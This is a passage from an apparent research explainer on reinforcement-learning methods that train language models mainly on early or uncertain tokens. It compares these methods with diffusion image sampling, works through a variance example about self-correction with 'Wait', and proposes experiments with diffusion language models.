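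He, Chen and colleagues provide better evidence for that choice by varying how strongly the draw favoured uncertain steps. A run with a more even draw collapsed after about 300 updates, while runs that concentrated on uncertain steps were more stable. They think the run collapsed because it repeatedly reinforced tokens that the model already predicted with confidence. Like Kunde and colleagues, they rewarded correct answers or working code, so it is unclear whether the same steps would suit training on human preferences.

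### How far the comparison with images holds

An image sampler can revise its early work, but an ordinary language model can't. The masked diffusion models in these experiments generate by denoising, like an image sampler, but keep each token once they have filled it in, like an ordinary language model. Kunde and colleagues leave models that can revise tokens to future work.

The first token also need not set the coarse structure, because language models generate text in reading order rather than from coarse to fine. An opening "Sure" may determine whether a model complies with a harmful request, but an opening "The" gives little indication of how a mathematical solution will end. A phrase such as "on the other hand" 400 tokens into an essay may affect its structure more than the opening sentence does.

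"Early" also means different things in different responses. The hundredth token may end a short answer or fall in the introduction to a long one. In a response of 1,000 tokens, the first half used by Qi, Qiu and colleagues contains 500 tokens, while a decay of 0.98 puts 98% of the weight on the first 200, so evidence for one method doesn't necessarily support the other. In an image model, by contrast, a given t always means the same mixture of picture and noise.

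A response can also change direction partway through. Suppose a model starts a problem correctly half the time, and always reaches the right answer when it does. After a wrong start, it writes "Wait" and corrects itself half the time, and otherwise gives a wrong answer. It is right 75% of the time overall, so the variance of the reward is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. The expected reward is 1 after a correct start and 0.5 after a wrong one, which has a variance of 0.0625. The start therefore accounts for only a third of the variance in reward, and the later choice of whether to write "Wait" accounts for the other two-thirds.

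Training on only the beginning could teach this model to start correctly more often, but would not directly train it to recover from a wrong start. Selecting uncertain tokens would probably include "Wait", wherever it appeared. If the model always corrected itself, the start would no longer affect whether the final answer was correct. People might still prefer an answer without the wrong start, so a preference reward could depend on the early tokens even where a correctness reward did not.

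With diffusion language models, researchers could separate the effect of a token's position in the text from the effect of when it is generated. They could vary the order in which the sampler fills in a response, then compare training on the first tokens in reading order with training on the first tokens generated. If the opening words were still the most useful to train on when the sampler filled them in last, their importance would come from their position in the text and not from the early denoising steps.
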